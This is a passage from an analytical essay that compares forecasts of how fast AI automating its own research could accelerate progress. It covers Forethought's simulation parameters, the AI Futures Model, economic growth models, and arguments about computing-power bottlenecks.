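Forethought uses a constant exponent in its forecast of how large a software intelligence explosion would be. The forecast starts from the scenario of 30 copies per researcher at thirtyfold speed, keeps the company's computing power fixed and assumes that nobody pauses to check the systems' safety or understand their work. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements would then compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. It thinks progress won't be 30 times as fast unless researchers find a radically new approach.

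Three years of recent progress correspond to a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the methods. Software accounts for about half of that progress, so a company that relied on software alone would need six years of software progress to make the same gain in one year.

Forethought's simulation repeats a simple step. Each time software doubles in quality, the next doubling takes

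2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long. Here r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles, and p is the combined exponent of 0.3 for parallel labor. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. This is the same condition as λ > β in the illustrative model, except that Forethought first multiplies λ by labor's share of software progress. As software nears a limit, r falls, and at the median values progress starts to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

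The table shows how much each assumption matters for the first ten doublings. With every parameter at its median and no limit on software, they take 3.2 months:

| Parameter | Forethought's range | Time for ten doublings, from the low end to the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 to 32, median 8 | 13 months to 3.5 weeks |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | 22 months to 2.1 months |
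| Exponent for parallel labor, p | 0.15 to 0.6, median 0.3 | 3.5 months to 2.8 months |

Parallel labor can matter more than the last row shows, even though Forethought calls p less important than the other parameters. The simulation draws the three values independently, but λ affects all of them. If β and labor's share stay at Forethought's median values and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, p falls to 0.2 and r falls from 1.2 to 0.8, so progress slows after the initial jump instead of accelerating. By Forethought's formula for copies and speed, the initial speedup falls from 15 to 11. The ten doublings take 3.3 months instead of 1.7.

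Forethought could reply that history determines r, so a lower λ would have to come with a lower β. The strength of this reply depends on how well history determines r. Forethought starts by estimating that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. It raises this to about 4, because better methods also make AI more capable, and then lowers it to 1.2, mainly because computing power won't be growing and the easy gains will be gone. Each adjustment is a rough judgment. Progress accelerates only if r stays above 1, and Forethought puts the chance of this at about 60%.

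*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises further doubts about such estimates. The estimates measure how efficiently a laboratory can train a model, whereas the number of copies depends on how efficiently it can run one. Computing power and research effort grew together, so some of the progress credited to better software may have required more chips. Economists have also tested these growth models mostly on economies that grow a few percent a year. Other errors may make the predicted takeoff too slow. If even a huge number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, a more capable system is worth more than any number of extra copies, and the estimates of r are too low.

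The three-month training run is also a problem for this forecast, because at median values the first doubling takes 11 days. In one variant of the simulation, the company uses part of its software progress to shorten training runs. Forethought still expects the explosion to compress more than three years of progress into one year, but a company that cuts a three-month run to one month without adding chips has to train with a third of the computation.

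### The AI Futures Model's forecast

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improving research taste drives the fastest takeoffs, rather than more parallel labor. Computing power limits what extra coding labor can add, so only research taste can sustain the feedback loop in which better AI systems choose better experiments, which produce better AI systems. In the model, progress becomes explosive if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The developers call this a "taste-only singularity".

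The model measures takeoff from the date when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff to the date of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually every mental task, is twice their lead over the median professional. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of takeoff in less than a year and a 43% chance of takeoff in less than three years. In some runs the intelligence explosion stalls, and AI needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

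Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which he thinks could make a substantial difference within a year. He also expects companies with abundant AI labor to switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks unknown errors in the model probably make its takeoff forecasts too fast, but he gives the other considerations more weight. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, trusts it less on takeoff speed than on the date when AI will automate coding.

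Because λ doesn't apply to taste, this forecast depends less on λ than Forethought's does and more on taste, which nobody can measure well. If AI systems were slow to develop good judgment about experiments, the forecast would no longer include the fastest takeoffs, however many copies the company ran.

### Weak links in the wider economy

Some economists also model the loop beyond AI companies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback from progress in one research field helping others and from higher output paying for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors.

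In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, whose 1995 formula contains λ, and Tonetti expect a much slower change. In their model of the American economy, automation makes growth accelerate for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

Jones and Tonetti attribute this to *weak links*. Every task in their model is essential and none can fully replace another, so unlimited output on most tasks still leaves total output limited by the rest. They also calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, essentially all the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, even with existing machines improving at the historical rate.

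The model has three scenarios. In one, AI eventually does everything and income becomes infinite. In another, people always have to do a few tasks, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve at them. The third lies in between. All three look very similar for the next 75 years. At least in this model, then, forecasts for the next few decades depend little on whether some tasks will always need people, and much more on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated.

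That speed also explains most of the difference between the two papers. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over all software research, and they say bottlenecks don't change their result as long as task automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on how automation has spread in the past. They estimated this by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did at different dates, which they call the weakest part of the paper, and they expect the numbers to change. They also forecast economic output rather than AI capability, and a laboratory could make its models far better at research long before the economy grew much faster.

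### Whether today's loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves itself strongly enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. For this to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

return to research effort × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better methods

The first is the ratio of λ to β, which they put at about 1. For the last, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition is then that each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, which means that AI trained with twice the efficiency doubles research effort.

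They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI had no effect on researchers' productivity at the start and had quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's employees reported. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold. To meet the condition, productivity would have had to rise about elevenfold over the same 16 points. The true gain was probably below 9%, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and human labor is only part of research effort. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift would give about 6% a point.

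The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that training efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of tenfold for the whole process of building a model and 1.5-fold for small training runs. With the tenfold figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. With the 1.5-fold figure, the threshold is 42%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the threefold a year they assume. If progress doesn't speed up to match, the return is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

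Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and they don't conclude that an acceleration is far off. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point is rising because later models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. They also warn that the loop could accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern that resembles Amdahl's law. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model.

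In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record at predicting events, put it at 8%. Forethought's 60% applies only once AI can do all the research, so someone who doubts that this will happen before 2029 could accept both sets of estimates.

### Arguments about speed, judgment and computing power

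People who expect a fast takeoff can accept a harsh penalty for parallel work, because it doesn't apply to faster thinking or better judgment. There is some evidence that AI judgment is improving. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with human researchers' decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models released in 2025. But these were single decisions within existing projects. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI agents will get good at improving benchmark scores but remain worse at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings.

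A related argument is that estimates based on today's laboratories assume today's way of working. With so much labor available, a company could check every experiment for bugs before running it, choose research that needs few chips, or build tools that let more copies work together. Trammell and Lifland both expect such changes.

By contrast, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that loss and repetition will grow as a company uses more agents and computing power. It expects AI to become central to building AI, but friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. The experiments with teams of agents support the point about repetition, since extra agents added less and less. They don't show that overall progress would become linear, because none of them let the agents improve the systems they ran on.

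The gains from AI speeding up its own development are still small. In one complete instance of this loop, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent built on language models, found better algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). But AlphaEvolve dates from 2025, and later systems do far more of the work.

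Those who expect a slower takeoff mostly argue that progress will be limited by computing power and by tasks AI can't do. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) analyses how such bottlenecks limit what more AI can add to research. The reply to this weak-links argument is that if AI can do every task in AI research, no human task is left to hold it back. Davidson and colleagues also show that bottlenecks matter less the faster automation spreads. The reply doesn't work for computing power, because experiments need chips whether people or AI design them.

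Cunningham and colleagues describe a stronger version of the computing argument, based on evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that training methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones. They estimate progress of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, AI capability might follow the rule

Capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T the computing power used in training. Better methods would then help only while A is below T. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could run millions of tireless researchers and still get nowhere once A reached T, because it couldn't train a model large enough to benefit from their discoveries. Parallel labor would have a ceiling, as under Amdahl's law, but only more chips could raise it.

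But the same evidence has another possible explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to look for anything else. If so, a company whose supply of chips stopped growing could have its copies look for methods that work at the scale it has. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart using past data, because the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.
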